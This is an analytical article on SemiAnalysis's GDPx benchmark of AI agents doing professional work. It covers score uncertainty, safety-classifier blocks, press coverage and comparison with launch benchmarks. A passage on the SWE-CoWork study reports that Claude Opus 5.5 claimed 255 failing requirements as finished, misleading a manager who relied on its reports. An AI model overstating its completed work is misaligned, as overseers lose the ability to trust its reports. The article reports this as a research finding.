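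To separate the two, SemiAnalysis also published a ranking without the three affected domains. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally dominate it, and only Carbon comes close to Opus and Astra. Kan and colleagues place open-weight models, which anyone can download, well behind, along with the models from Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came fourth on the main leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5.1, so much of its score evidently came from the excluded domains. Kan and colleagues call it the best available cybersecurity model by a meaningful margin.

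Kan and colleagues think one could argue for either leaderboard. A blocked model is less useful to a biologist, so the main ranking reflects the product customers get. But if the aim is to measure intelligence, it seems unfair to penalize a model for work it never got to attempt. Both arguments are sound, and the choice depends on what the ranking is for. For a company choosing a model for security work, a block is as bad as a failure, unless the developer offers approved users a program with fewer restrictions. The ranking without the three domains is fairer for comparing Google's research with OpenAI's.

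Dropping whole domains is a blunt correction because the classifiers intervene only sometimes, so it also discards many tasks that weren't blocked for any model. Dropping only the blocked tasks would keep more data, but each model would be scored on a different set of tasks, and the blocked ones might be harder or easier than the rest.

Removing classifiers wouldn't eliminate refusals either. When SemiAnalysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra later in November, it found weaker classifiers than on GPT-6 Astra, but the new model itself declined some of the tasks that the old filters had blocked. The score is the same whether a filter or the model refuses a task, but a developer can switch off a separate filter for a trusted customer more easily than it can remove refusals the model learned in training.

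### How much a lead of 1.1 points means

Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% and Carbon scored 10.9%. On a test of 206 tasks, that 1.1-point gap equals about two tasks, so a different set of tasks might change the order.

A rough answer comes from treating each task as a single pass or fail with a 12% chance of success. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays through chance, is then

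√(0.12 × 0.88 / 206) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points.

A range of about two standard errors on each side of Opus's score runs from roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. Carbon's standard error, by the same formula, is 2.2 points. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is about 3.1 points, nearly three times the lead. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least 1.1 points would appear about seven times in ten.

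GDPx is more complicated than this statistical model. Weighting the domains equally changes the result very little if they are about the same size, but adds noise if some contain only a handful of tasks. Partial grading usually reduces the noise. Three attempts per task also help, though how much depends on why models fail. If a model either always or never solves a given task, repeating it adds no information, and the standard error stays at 2.3 points. If the model has the same 12% chance at every task on every attempt, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Even then, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points, which is larger than Opus's lead.

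A paired comparison would be more precise. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other failed help to tell them apart. As a simplified example, suppose Opus solved 25 tasks and Carbon 22, which slightly exaggerates the lead, and that both solved 20 of the same tasks. Opus alone then solved five and Carbon alone solved two. If the models were equal and each of those seven tasks were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. In the most favorable case for Opus, it solved everything Carbon did and three more tasks, and a 3–0 split occurs by chance one time in four.

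SemiAnalysis could give a somewhat sharper answer from its full data, which include three attempts at every task and partial credit in some domains. For now, Opus's first place over Carbon is weak evidence that Opus is the better model. But by the rough method above, with a threshold of two standard errors, Opus is clearly ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and the models below it, though not of the eight models directly below Opus.

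The domain results are much less certain. The average domain has about 19 tasks, so a score of 15% has a standard error of around 8 points before allowing for repeated attempts. New tasks could easily reverse a narrow win such as Carbon's in software engineering. With 20 models competing in 11 domains, a few of the winners were probably lucky.

The leaderboard would be easier to interpret if it showed intervals, as some similar benchmarks do. On APEX-Agents, a test of long tasks in banking, law and consulting, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5% ± 4.9. These intervals overlap, so readers can see that the order of the two models is uncertain.

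What an interval covers also matters. The DeepSWE data that Epoch AI uses has a run-to-run interval, based on four attempts at every task, which shows how much the score would vary if the same model took the same test again. Buyers usually want to know how much the score would vary with other tasks of the same kind, which this interval doesn't measure.

### Limits of the design

Most of the 206 tasks appear to be private. This guards against contamination, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether the tasks are fair and must trust SemiAnalysis and its partners to have checked them.

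That trust matters most in finance and legal, where nearly every model scores exactly zero. The tasks may be extremely hard, as Kan and colleagues believe, but a grading rule that rejected good work or instructions that left out something essential would also produce zeros. Publishing one legal task, with a lawyer's successful answer and the models' failed ones, would do a lot to show which explanation is right.

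A score of exactly zero in a domain shows that success is rare, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a domain has 19 tasks and a model attempts each three times, for 57 attempts in total. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the model would still fail all 57 about a third of the time.

SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have published a human baseline, which is the score that skilled people get on the same tasks. Without one, we can't tell whether 12% is far below a professional's standard or close to it. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this problem in GDPval by making comparison with human experts the main measure. A baseline for GDPx would be expensive because it would need separate specialists for each domain, working with the same files and time limits as the agents. Their scores could also be lower than expected, since experts make mistakes too and binary grading can fail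 a whole task for one mistake. If specialists averaged 60%, then 40 of the 88 points between 12% and a perfect score would lie above the human level.

GDPx also has few tasks for the range of work it covers. It averages 19 per domain, while GDPval's full set has at least 30 for each of its 44 occupations. Nineteen legal tasks can't cover contracts, litigation, tax and patents in any depth, so a legal score depends heavily on which parts of the law the partner chose.

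The last limit is that at least one of GDPx's partners sells training data to the companies whose models GDPx ranks. Datacurve supplies complex coding datasets to AI labs and had signed multimillion-dollar contracts with them by October 2025, according to AI Engineer. The University of Waterloo's *CS-led startup secures $17.7M to transform AI training data* (2025) describes Datacurve's product as training sets for fine-tuning AI models. Fleet, GDPx's alignment partner, may be a second case. Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* reports on a startup of that name, apparently the same company, that builds and sells reinforcement learning environments. These are practice settings, such as a copy of Excel, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its results.

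The overlap is hard to avoid. A training environment and an agent benchmark have nearly the same parts (a task, some tools and a way of grading the result), so the companies that are best at making one are usually good at making the other. Kan and colleagues largely credit such startups with the past year's improvement in specialized benchmarks.

There is no evidence that any partner sold GDPx tasks to a developer. A milder and more plausible problem is that a developer could have trained its model on thousands of other coding tasks bought from Datacurve. The model might then do better on GDPx's software tasks than on a real customer's code, because it was trained on Datacurve's style of instructions and grading. SemiAnalysis could help readers judge which models might have this advantage by listing which developers buy from which partners. The partners also have a commercial reason to write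 tasks that today's models fail, since developers have little use for training tasks their models can already do, and this would lower every model's score.

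## How the press set GDPx against the launch tables

There seem to have been only about six articles on GDPx in the week after its release, all on technology sites, and three of those drew on another site's story. Most emphasized one of two results from the same leaderboard. One was that the best AI agent had scored only 12%, which makes agents look nearly useless. The other was that Google's new model, Carbon, had come second at about a third of the winner's cost, which makes it look like a bargain.

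### The headlines

The Decoder, an AI news site, ran the headline "No AI agent scores above 12 percent on SemiAnalysis' new real-world work benchmark". Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026) is a French summary of that article. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, a second model checks the sources, and no human reads the articles before publication. Tamindir had run a similar headline in Turkey two days earlier.

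The other three articles were mainly about Google. 9to5Google, which covers Google's products, reported Carbon's result on November 2. *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026), from Brazil's TecStudio, and *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位*, from Japan's HelenTech, both drew on that report. HelenTech mostly covers Chromebooks, Pixel phones and other Google products, so its readers presumably cared more about where Google's model finished than about how low the top score was.

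| Outlet | Date (2026) | Headline in English | What the 12% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TecStudio | November 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly loses to Claude in benchmark, but wins on cost | Not mentioned in the text |
| HelenTech | November 3 | Gemini 4 Carbon second on the GDPx benchmark, at just over $16 per task | A score |
| Tamindir | November 3 | Best AI agent couldn't pass 12% in new test | The share of tasks completed |
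| The Decoder | By November 5 | No AI agent scores above 12 percent on SemiAnalysis' new real-world work benchmark | A score |
| Le Fil IA | November 5 | No AI agent exceeds 12% on SemiAnalysis' new benchmark of real professional tasks | A success rate |

### The misreading of 12%

Tamindir's introduction treats the 12% as a completion rate, but the key points just below it have the correct version, that Opus came first with 12%. Le Fil IA also treats it as a completion rate, writing that no model exceeds "12 % de réussite" (12% success). HelenTech and The Decoder's headline avoided the mistake by keeping the word "score", as Kan and colleagues had in their announcement.

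The mistake probably doesn't overturn Le Fil IA's conclusion that the best models usually fail, at least on GDPx's own tasks. An attempt that finishes a task earns full credit, and every other attempt earns at least zero, so the share of attempts that succeed can't be higher than the average credit. If Opus earned 12% of the credit on a simple average over all its attempts, it finished at most 12% of them, and fewer if some of that credit came from partly correct work. GDPx weights its domains equally, so the simple average could be somewhat higher or lower than 12%, but it's unlikely to be high enough to change the conclusion.

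Le Fil IA says the best models fail at realistic work in the vast majority of cases, which is a bigger leap than the misread percentage. SemiAnalysis set out to collect very hard tasks in a few valuable fields, so a low score on them doesn't show how often an agent would fail at ordinary office work.

A completion rate and an average score can also look comparable when they aren't. Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved just 3% of the tasks on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects on which Carbon later trailed several rivals. Each project gives the agent thousands of files, such as emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts. The 3% was a completion rate because it counted only the tasks on which the model met every grading criterion, about three of 91.

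The earlier 3% and November's 12% can't show that agents had become four times better at professional work, because the tasks are different and GDPx gives partial credit in some domains. The AA-Briefcase results also included more flattering numbers. At least one model scored above 50% on 60 of the 91 tasks, so a headline could have said that AI agents get more than half marks on most office projects.

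Le Fil IA also reports two criticisms of GDPx from unnamed observers. They say each domain has few tasks, which is correct and makes the domain scores unreliable. They also say test conditions differed between models, which may have favored some agents. That could matter a great deal, given how much a harness can change a score, but Le Fil IA doesn't say what the differences were.

It then concludes from the small gap between Opus and Carbon that the big developers are still very close to each other. The first criticism undermines this conclusion, because a small gap on a noisy test is only weak evidence of a small difference in ability.

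### Second place at a third of the cost

TecStudio gives costs of about $16 per task for Carbon, $51 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $54 for GPT-6 Astra. It gives the scores only in a chart, so a reader who skips the chart learns that Carbon narrowly lost, but not that it earned only 10.9% of the credit. A box near the top also shows a large "3x" captioned as Carbon's cost relative to Opus, when it is Opus that costs about three times as much as Carbon.

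Carbon still costs about a third as much as Opus after a simple adjustment for their scores. Dividing the cost per task by the GDPx score gives roughly $147 for each full task's worth of credit from Carbon and $425 from Opus.

The cost gap between Carbon and Opus might narrow when Carbon's launch discount ends. Artificial Analysis used the standard price in its charts, which is twice the discounted price, but TecStudio doesn't say which price SemiAnalysis used. If the $16 included the discount, the same work would cost about $32 at the standard price, nearly two-thirds of the cost of Opus.

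Carbon's second place also depends on which domains are included. TecStudio and HelenTech both report the alternative ranking, which excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In that ranking, GPT-6 Astra moves into first place, and GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also overtake Carbon, leaving it fourth at best. Either headline would therefore mislead a company that does no work in those three domains.

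The cost advantage didn't last long either. On launch day, only Opus scored higher than Carbon, and it cost more. By November 26, Kan and colleagues reported that every model on the cost-performance frontier (the models that no other model beats on both cost and score) was OpenAI's except DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, at the very cheap end. TecStudio had recommended Carbon to readers who wanted the best value among the strongest models, but within four weeks at least one OpenAI model was a better choice on GDPx's figures.

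### The contrast with Google's figures

TecStudio contrasts GDPx with the launch table most directly. It says that Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on several of Google's benchmarks, and that results can be very different depending on the benchmark. It also shows a chart of Google's results beside the GDPx chart. It credits both charts to the 9to5Google article, so 9to5Google probably put them together first. HelenTech links to Google's announcement when it introduces Carbon, but bases its account of the ranking on SemiAnalysis' figures.

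TecStudio is fair in that it compares rank with rank and doesn't accuse Google of anything. But it calls Google's figures "internal benchmarks", which wrongly suggests that Google wrote all the tests and produced all the scores.

TecStudio's article also opens by saying that Carbon doesn't lead the rankings, but doesn't mention that Artificial Analysis had put it first on its general index five days earlier. This makes the disagreement seem to be only between Google and an independent tester, when independent testers also disagreed with each other.

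Larger outlets continued to report Carbon's lead. On November 3, two days after GDPx came out, Tom's Hardware published *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), whose full headline described Carbon as "narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5". The day before, TecStudio had said that Carbon narrowly lost to Opus. Both headlines can be right, because Carbon led Opus by a point on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed it by about a point on GDPx. On November 10, Franzen still described Carbon's launch benchmarks as having led the industry at the time.

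The Tom's Hardware headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on benchmarks. That claim is harder to defend, because Carbon did better than Argon in Google's internal tests but worse in Artificial Analysis's test.

### Google's response and the dispute over Neon

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded with a post praising benchmarks with headroom. He had little reason to object to GDPx, since Carbon had come second at a low cost per task and the top score of 12% left Google plenty of room to announce improvements later.

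The sharper disagreement, mostly on social media, was about Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon. After Neon's release on November 18, some users of Twitter (now X) declared it the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues called it an impressive improvement that was "still overrated". Neon came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%, just behind Carbon and well behind GPT-6.2 Astra (19.3%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (16.4%). It led in biology, but Kan and colleagues again think the likely reason is its rivals' refusals.

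Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) supports part of this criticism. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, third behind the same two models, so neither tester found it to be the best in the world. Neon scored one point above Carbon on that index and 0.8 points below it on GDPx, but gaps that small mean very little.

Kan and colleagues also say that Gemini is "decisively behind" both OpenAI and Anthropic in nearly all of GDPx's domains. Overall, Neon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 9.2 points and Fable by 6.3. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, those gaps are roughly 2.7 and 1.9 standard errors, and the larger one would be hard to explain by luck. This is fairly good evidence that Gemini is behind, but "decisively" is a bit strong, and the results for single domains rest on far fewer tasks.

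To explain Neon's reputation, they argue that most people who post about models don't have problems hard enough to show the difference between them, and instead notice how pleasant a model is to work with. They agree that OpenAI's newest models are "extremely unpleasant" to work with, and blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for the models to imitate.

This is plausible, but SemiAnalysis is inconsistent about how much weight to give impressions. TecStudio and HelenTech report that, at the launch, the firm described its ranking without the three filtered domains as closer to its own subjective impressions of the models. When users' impressions disagreed with GDPx three weeks later, Kan and colleagues favored the benchmark. They may be better judges than the average Twitter user, but they would need evidence besides GDPx to show it.

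There are also good reasons to prefer Neon that have little to do with its manners. By Artificial Analysis' measurements, Neon takes about 21 minutes per task on the general index, compared with 36 for Carbon, and costs about 17% less than Carbon at the standard price. The difference from its rivals is larger in coding:

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
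| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

A programmer who gets code of the same quality from Neon for about half the price could reasonably call it the best model available. In their subtitle, Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra, the overall winner, as "bad at SWE" (software engineering). The people praising Neon and complaining about Astra were probably mostly programmers, so they may have judged both models correctly for their own work.

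## Why GDPx scores are so much lower than launch scores

Carbon scored 10.9% on GDPx, far below the scores in Google's launch table. Comparing the two mixes up the level of the scores, the order of the models and how both changed during November. The headlines were about the level, which is the weakest evidence of the three about whether Google's table was accurate.

### From a low score to an inflated claim

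Someone who thinks GDPx exposes the launch tables is relying on an argument roughly like this:

1. Carbon scored 10.9% on GDPx.
2. Google's launch table gave Carbon far higher scores, such as 88.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
3. The two kinds of test measure about the same ability at about the same difficulty.
4. So at least one of the scores must be wrong.
5. Google had a reason to exaggerate, so the wrong scores are probably Google's.

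The argument fails because the tests are not equally difficult. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor, but 8.2% on GDPx. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, it passed 10.8% of attempts, the best result of any model. All three tests cover professional work, and Anthropic ran none of them. Mercor had no obvious reason to inflate the score of another company's model about ninefold, so a large gap between two tests does not prove inflation.

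Even if a GDPx score and a launch score really conflicted, the GDPx score could be the wrong one, because safety classifiers and unfair tasks both lower GDPx scores.

### Tasks that models fail

GDPx scores are low partly because SemiAnalysis was looking for tasks that the best models fail. Kan and colleagues write that it takes real expertise to make a finance or cybersecurity task that models like GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 "can only solve < 20% of the time" and that is hard for the right reasons. They don't say that all 206 tasks had to meet this threshold, but it suggests the difficulty they were aiming for. A top score of 12% is about what you'd expect from tasks that hard.

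A made-up example shows how much such a filter can lower a score. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 1,000 ordinary tasks in some field. A benchmark maker keeps only the 300 tasks that the model solves less than a fifth of the time. The model's benchmark score is its average on those tasks, 8%, although it solves 82% of the 700 tasks left out. The 8% and the 60% are both correct, but a reader can't work out the 60% from the 8% without knowing what the filter removed.

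The filter also keeps broken tasks, because models fail those as well. If 50 of the original 1,000 tasks had faulty instructions or grading, all 50 would probably get through, and the share of faulty tasks would rise from 5% to 17%. Having experts write the tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had experts attempt 96 of the benchmark's 480 tasks, none of which they had worked on before. They found minor problems with the prompt, grading or labels in 10% of these tasks, then fixed similar problems in the rest of the benchmark. Flaws on that scale couldn't explain a score of 12%, because a perfect agent would still score about 90% if a tenth of GDPx's tasks were impossible.

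A filter may also lower scores most for the models that task writers use to build it. For APEX-Agents, task writers could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Those three models scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%, while the two top scorers, Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%), weren't used to test drafts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and might have beaten it anyway, but it's odd that Flash, Google's cheaper model, beat Pro. This evidence is only suggestive, since Grok 4 wasn't used either and scored 15.2%.

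If SemiAnalysis's partners tried out their tasks on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, GDPx could slightly understate those two models' performance relative to Carbon, which Google announced only four days before the benchmark came out. Kan and colleagues don't say which models the partners used.

A low first score can also rise quickly. The best agent on APEX-Agents scored 24.0% in early 2026, and by late September Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5%. Mercor released version 1.1 of the benchmark in between, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Still, the 24% did not prove that launch scores were exaggerated, since the gap shrank without any developer correcting a number.

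### One piece of work, two scores

The grading rule can lower a score just as much. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), the best experiment on this, tested 11 models in a simulated software company. Each of the 101 assignments involved a different real open-source project. The agent started with a short handover text and had to get the rest of the information from workplace records and 26 colleagues simulated by another language model.

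The assignments were large. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the agent had eight hours, that about six colleagues held the key requirements for a typical assignment, and that the average reference solution added nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

Lei and colleagues scored the same work in two ways. The first score is the share of new tests the agent's code passed. These tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. The second is the completion rate, which counts an assignment as complete only if the agent met every requirement and broke nothing that already worked (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*).

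| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

OpenAI could truthfully report either 63% (tests) or 8% (completed assignments) in a launch table. The choice would also change the ranking, because Opus is ahead on tests and Astra is ahead on completed assignments, though both gaps are tiny.

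To test whether the completion rate was low because the agents never found out what their colleagues wanted, Lei et al. gave Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Astra's share of passed tests rose to about 79%, but it still completed only eight assignments.

It is surprising that the completion rate didn't change. Suppose every assignment had the same number of independent parts, and Astra had a 62.9% chance of getting each one right. About 5.5 parts per assignment would then produce the observed completion rate, since 0.629^5.5 ≈ 0.08. Raising the chance to 79% should have lifted completion to 0.79^5.5 ≈ 0.27, or about 28 assignments. Since it didn't, the extra passes must have gone mostly to assignments in which something else was still wrong, so the completion rate didn't reflect a real improvement in the code.

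But the strict score also catches failures that the lenient one misses. Lei and colleagues found that Opus put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests, so a manager who relied on its reports would have thought much more of the work was done than really was. This detailed analysis covers only Opus, and GPT-6 Astra classified the behavior, so the causes are less certain than the scores.

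Other benchmarks show the same kind of gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) cites a test by the payments company Stripe in which agents averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In the original APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but fully completed 24.0% of tasks. Both scores in each comparison grade the same work, so the difference between them comes from the grading rule.

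Strict grading can explain only part of Opus's low score of 12% on GDPx. Finance and legal, where binary grading is the default and nearly every model scored zero, make up 2/11 of the total. Assuming Opus scored zero in both, half marks there would have raised its total from 12.0% to 21.1%, and full marks would have raised it to only 30.2%. Unless several other domains are graded as strictly, Opus lost most of the missing credit because the tasks were hard.

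### Strict tests with high scores

Strict grading doesn't necessarily produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies, and in each one an agent works a nine-hour day with 15 simulated colleagues. The agent solves a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

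Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* is just as strict about answers based on long professional documents. So is Agents' Last Exam, a collection of real assignments from more than 250 professionals, which PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes. The best scores on these strict tests vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Requirement for a pass | Latest top score found |
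|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, using files and office software | Every criterion | 75.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) |
| ORGWorld | A nine-hour day in a simulated company | Every duty, and no prohibited action | 69.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 (December) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | Every criterion | 33.4%, Gemini 4 Neon (November) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 work assignments from 55 industries | A correct and complete product | 26.2%, Codex with GPT-5.5 (July) |
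| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax assignments with client files | 95% of the rubric | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (August) |
| SWE-CoWork | Software development with simulated colleagues | Every test | 7.9%, GPT-6 Astra (November) |

The scores come from different months and different sets of models, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of difficulty. The Agents' Last Exam score is almost certainly out of date, because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.5.

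A large part of the variation probably comes from how much work each pass requires. Passing a task in the original APEX-Agents meant meeting about four criteria on average, and 422 of its 480 tasks required only a written message. One task was to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from two figures in the files. If the current version also averages four criteria and failures are independent, a 75.5% pass rate means the agent meets each criterion about 93% of the time. With the same reliability, it would pass 47% of tasks with 11 criteria and 12% of tasks with 30. SWE-CoWork shows that failures aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but an agent that meets most criteria can still get a very low score if each task has enough of them.

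A model can fail a task because of one small error. In an example from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to read a medical document and name the types of Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, associated with one gene. It met 10 of 11 criteria but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate type. Whether that answer deserves a zero depends on what a doctor would do with it.

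The longest assignments are much harder still. PYMNTS reports an average pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, and 8.6% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one run with huge computing resources, an agent used 763 million tokens at a cost of $630 and succeeded only 2.9% of the time. At least on this tier, low scores don't seem to result from a harness that gives agents too little computing power.

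Some tests also count mistakes that other benchmarks ignore. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can act like senior engineers, an agent whose code works can still fail for overstating one result or not mentioning a risk. The strongest agents pass about half their attempts.

### Evidence that would show inflation

A launch score is inflated if the developer reports a better result on a test than its model's performance justifies. The most direct evidence of inflation would be a clearly lower score from an outsider who reran the same version of the benchmark with the same settings and harness. Google's table contained no GDPx score for Carbon, so SemiAnalysis's 10.9% doesn't contradict a score Google reported. If Google had published a GDPx score of 25%, the 10.9% would be strong evidence against it.

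The shortfall would also have to be larger than chance would explain. On a test of 200 pass-or-fail tasks where a model scores about 80%, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of up to 4 points. A rerun that came out 3 points lower would mean little, but a 15-point drop would need an explanation. That explanation might still be innocent, such as a difference in the harness, which caused the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

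Januschewsky found no independent rerun of Carbon's security scores at launch. Those scores could still be inflated, but GDPx adds almost no evidence that they are.

Detecting contamination, which a rerun would miss, takes new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Mercor has extended several public benchmarks with tasks of its own, including BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web:

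| Model | Original BrowseComp | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 37.6 |

Either contamination or harder questions would produce drops like these. The differences between the drops don't show which is the cause, because scores on an easy test bunch together near the top and a harder test spreads them out. The two models that fell furthest, Luna and DeepSeek Flash, are also cheap models, which one would expect to do worse on hard questions.

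Mercor could check whether contamination or a difference in difficulty better explains the gap by having skilled people attempt both sets of questions. If people found them equally hard, contamination would become the more likely explanation. Comparing models' scores on the two sets comes much closer to a real test of launch scores than GDPx does, because both sets measure the same skill.

### The order of the models

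The Artificial Analysis index and GDPx rank Carbon and its two main rivals similarly, with only first and second place swapped. On the October 28 index, Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Kan and colleagues reported GDPx scores of 12.0% for Opus, 10.9% for Carbon and 9.6% for Astra.

Relative gaps between models look bigger on GDPx because the scores are small. Opus earned 12.0% of the available credit and Astra 9.6%, so Opus earned 25% more. On the Artificial Analysis index, Carbon scored only 4% higher than Astra. The GDPx gap looks minor when measured by missed credit, since Opus missed 88.0% and Astra 90.4%.

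The matching order isn't strong evidence that the two tests agree, either. Three models can finish in six possible orders, and three of those either match a given order or differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so chance alone would produce this much agreement half the time. Both tests also put Carbon close to its two rivals, which is more informative because the scores listed on the GDPx leaderboard went as low as 2.7%.

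Google's count of wins is harder to reconcile with GDPx. Carbon came first on 15 of 17 tests in the launch table, but in only two of the eight GDPx domains for which Kan and colleagues named a winner. If Carbon had a 15-in-17 chance of winning each domain, it would almost never win as few as two of eight.

Carbon likely came first less often on GDPx because Google chose the 17 tests, while SemiAnalysis chose the GDPx domains, and because Carbon had 19 rivals on GDPx, including a Meta model that was unusually good at cybersecurity. So "first on 15 of 17" was a poor forecast of how often Carbon would win elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of how Google presented Carbon, but it would apply even if every score in the table were correct.

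### The results of November 26

Carbon's fall from second place to fifth is easy to misread as a worse result. In their second report, Kan and colleagues gave Carbon exactly the same score as before:

| Model | Announced | GDPx score and rank, November 1 | GDPx score and rank, November 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | – | 19.3%, 1st |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | – | 16.4%, 2nd |
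| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | 10.9%, 2nd | 10.9%, 5th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | – | 10.1%, 6th |

By November 26, four models were ahead of Carbon, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Opus 5.5 was presumably still one of them, so three were newcomers: GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and probably GPT-6.2 Sol.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on this benchmark, twice GPT-6 Astra's 9.6%, and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, nearly twice Fable 5.1's 8.5%. If we treat each task as a single pass or fail, as before, these gains are about 2.8 and 2.4 standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain either.

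Weaker safety classifiers may have contributed to Astra's gain, but they can't easily explain all of it. Classifiers sometimes intervene in three of the 11 domains. If Astra had improved only in those three, its average there would have had to rise by about 36 points to raise the total by 9.7. The choice of tasks may also have contributed. If the partners discarded tasks that the older models could already do, the newer models would gain some points just by failing on different tasks.

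Kan and colleagues call Google "decisively behind" OpenAI and Anthropic. Classifiers probably make Google's deficit look smaller than it is, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models seem to lose more credit to blocks and refusals than Google's do.

SemiAnalysis's failed prediction of Gemini's demise is a better reason for caution, though mainly about any suggestion that Google will stay behind. The GDPx scores are measurements, and a firm that is bad at forecasting Google's future can still grade 206 tasks correctly. SemiAnalysis had also ranked Carbon second at the start of the month, which isn't what one would expect from a tester determined to make Google look bad.

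Other tests support a weaker version of the claim, that Google was probably behind overall in late November but not in every kind of professional work. Artificial Analysis also placed Neon behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on its general index. In Wong's simulated companies, Fable solved about 39 of the 56 days and Carbon 31, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. On GDP.pdf, however, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini models in the top three places.

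The size of the deficit also depends on which Google model you pick. Carbon was 1.1 points behind the top GDPx score on November 1, and the models that overtook it came out 12 to 20 days after Google announced it. Neon is newer than all of them, but Google presents it as a cheaper model, so its 10.1% score isn't a good measure of the best model Google could build by then.

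## What the gap means for companies adopting AI agents

Commentators on GDPx and on Carbon's release gave companies quite different advice. Le Fil IA was the most cautious. Its article on GDPx warned companies considering giving whole processes to agents that even the best models usually fail at realistic work. A short commentary below the article said the result should temper the enthusiasm of people who promise to hand entire occupations to an agent next year, but advised caution about the exact figures.

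Januschewsky, who writes for small Austrian firms, uses leaderboards only as a rough filter and gives more weight to how a model performs in a firm's own workflow. Franzen told buyers to consider not only the token price but also how many tokens, retries and human corrections are needed to finish a job. Kan and colleagues recommended choosing a model by field, because they think people underestimate how much safety classifiers affect which model is best for a particular use.

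Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the early money in AI to come from a few demanding fields, the same ones in which the best agent scored 12%. On their view, the low score is a guide to future revenue, whereas on Le Fil IA's it is a reason for caution.

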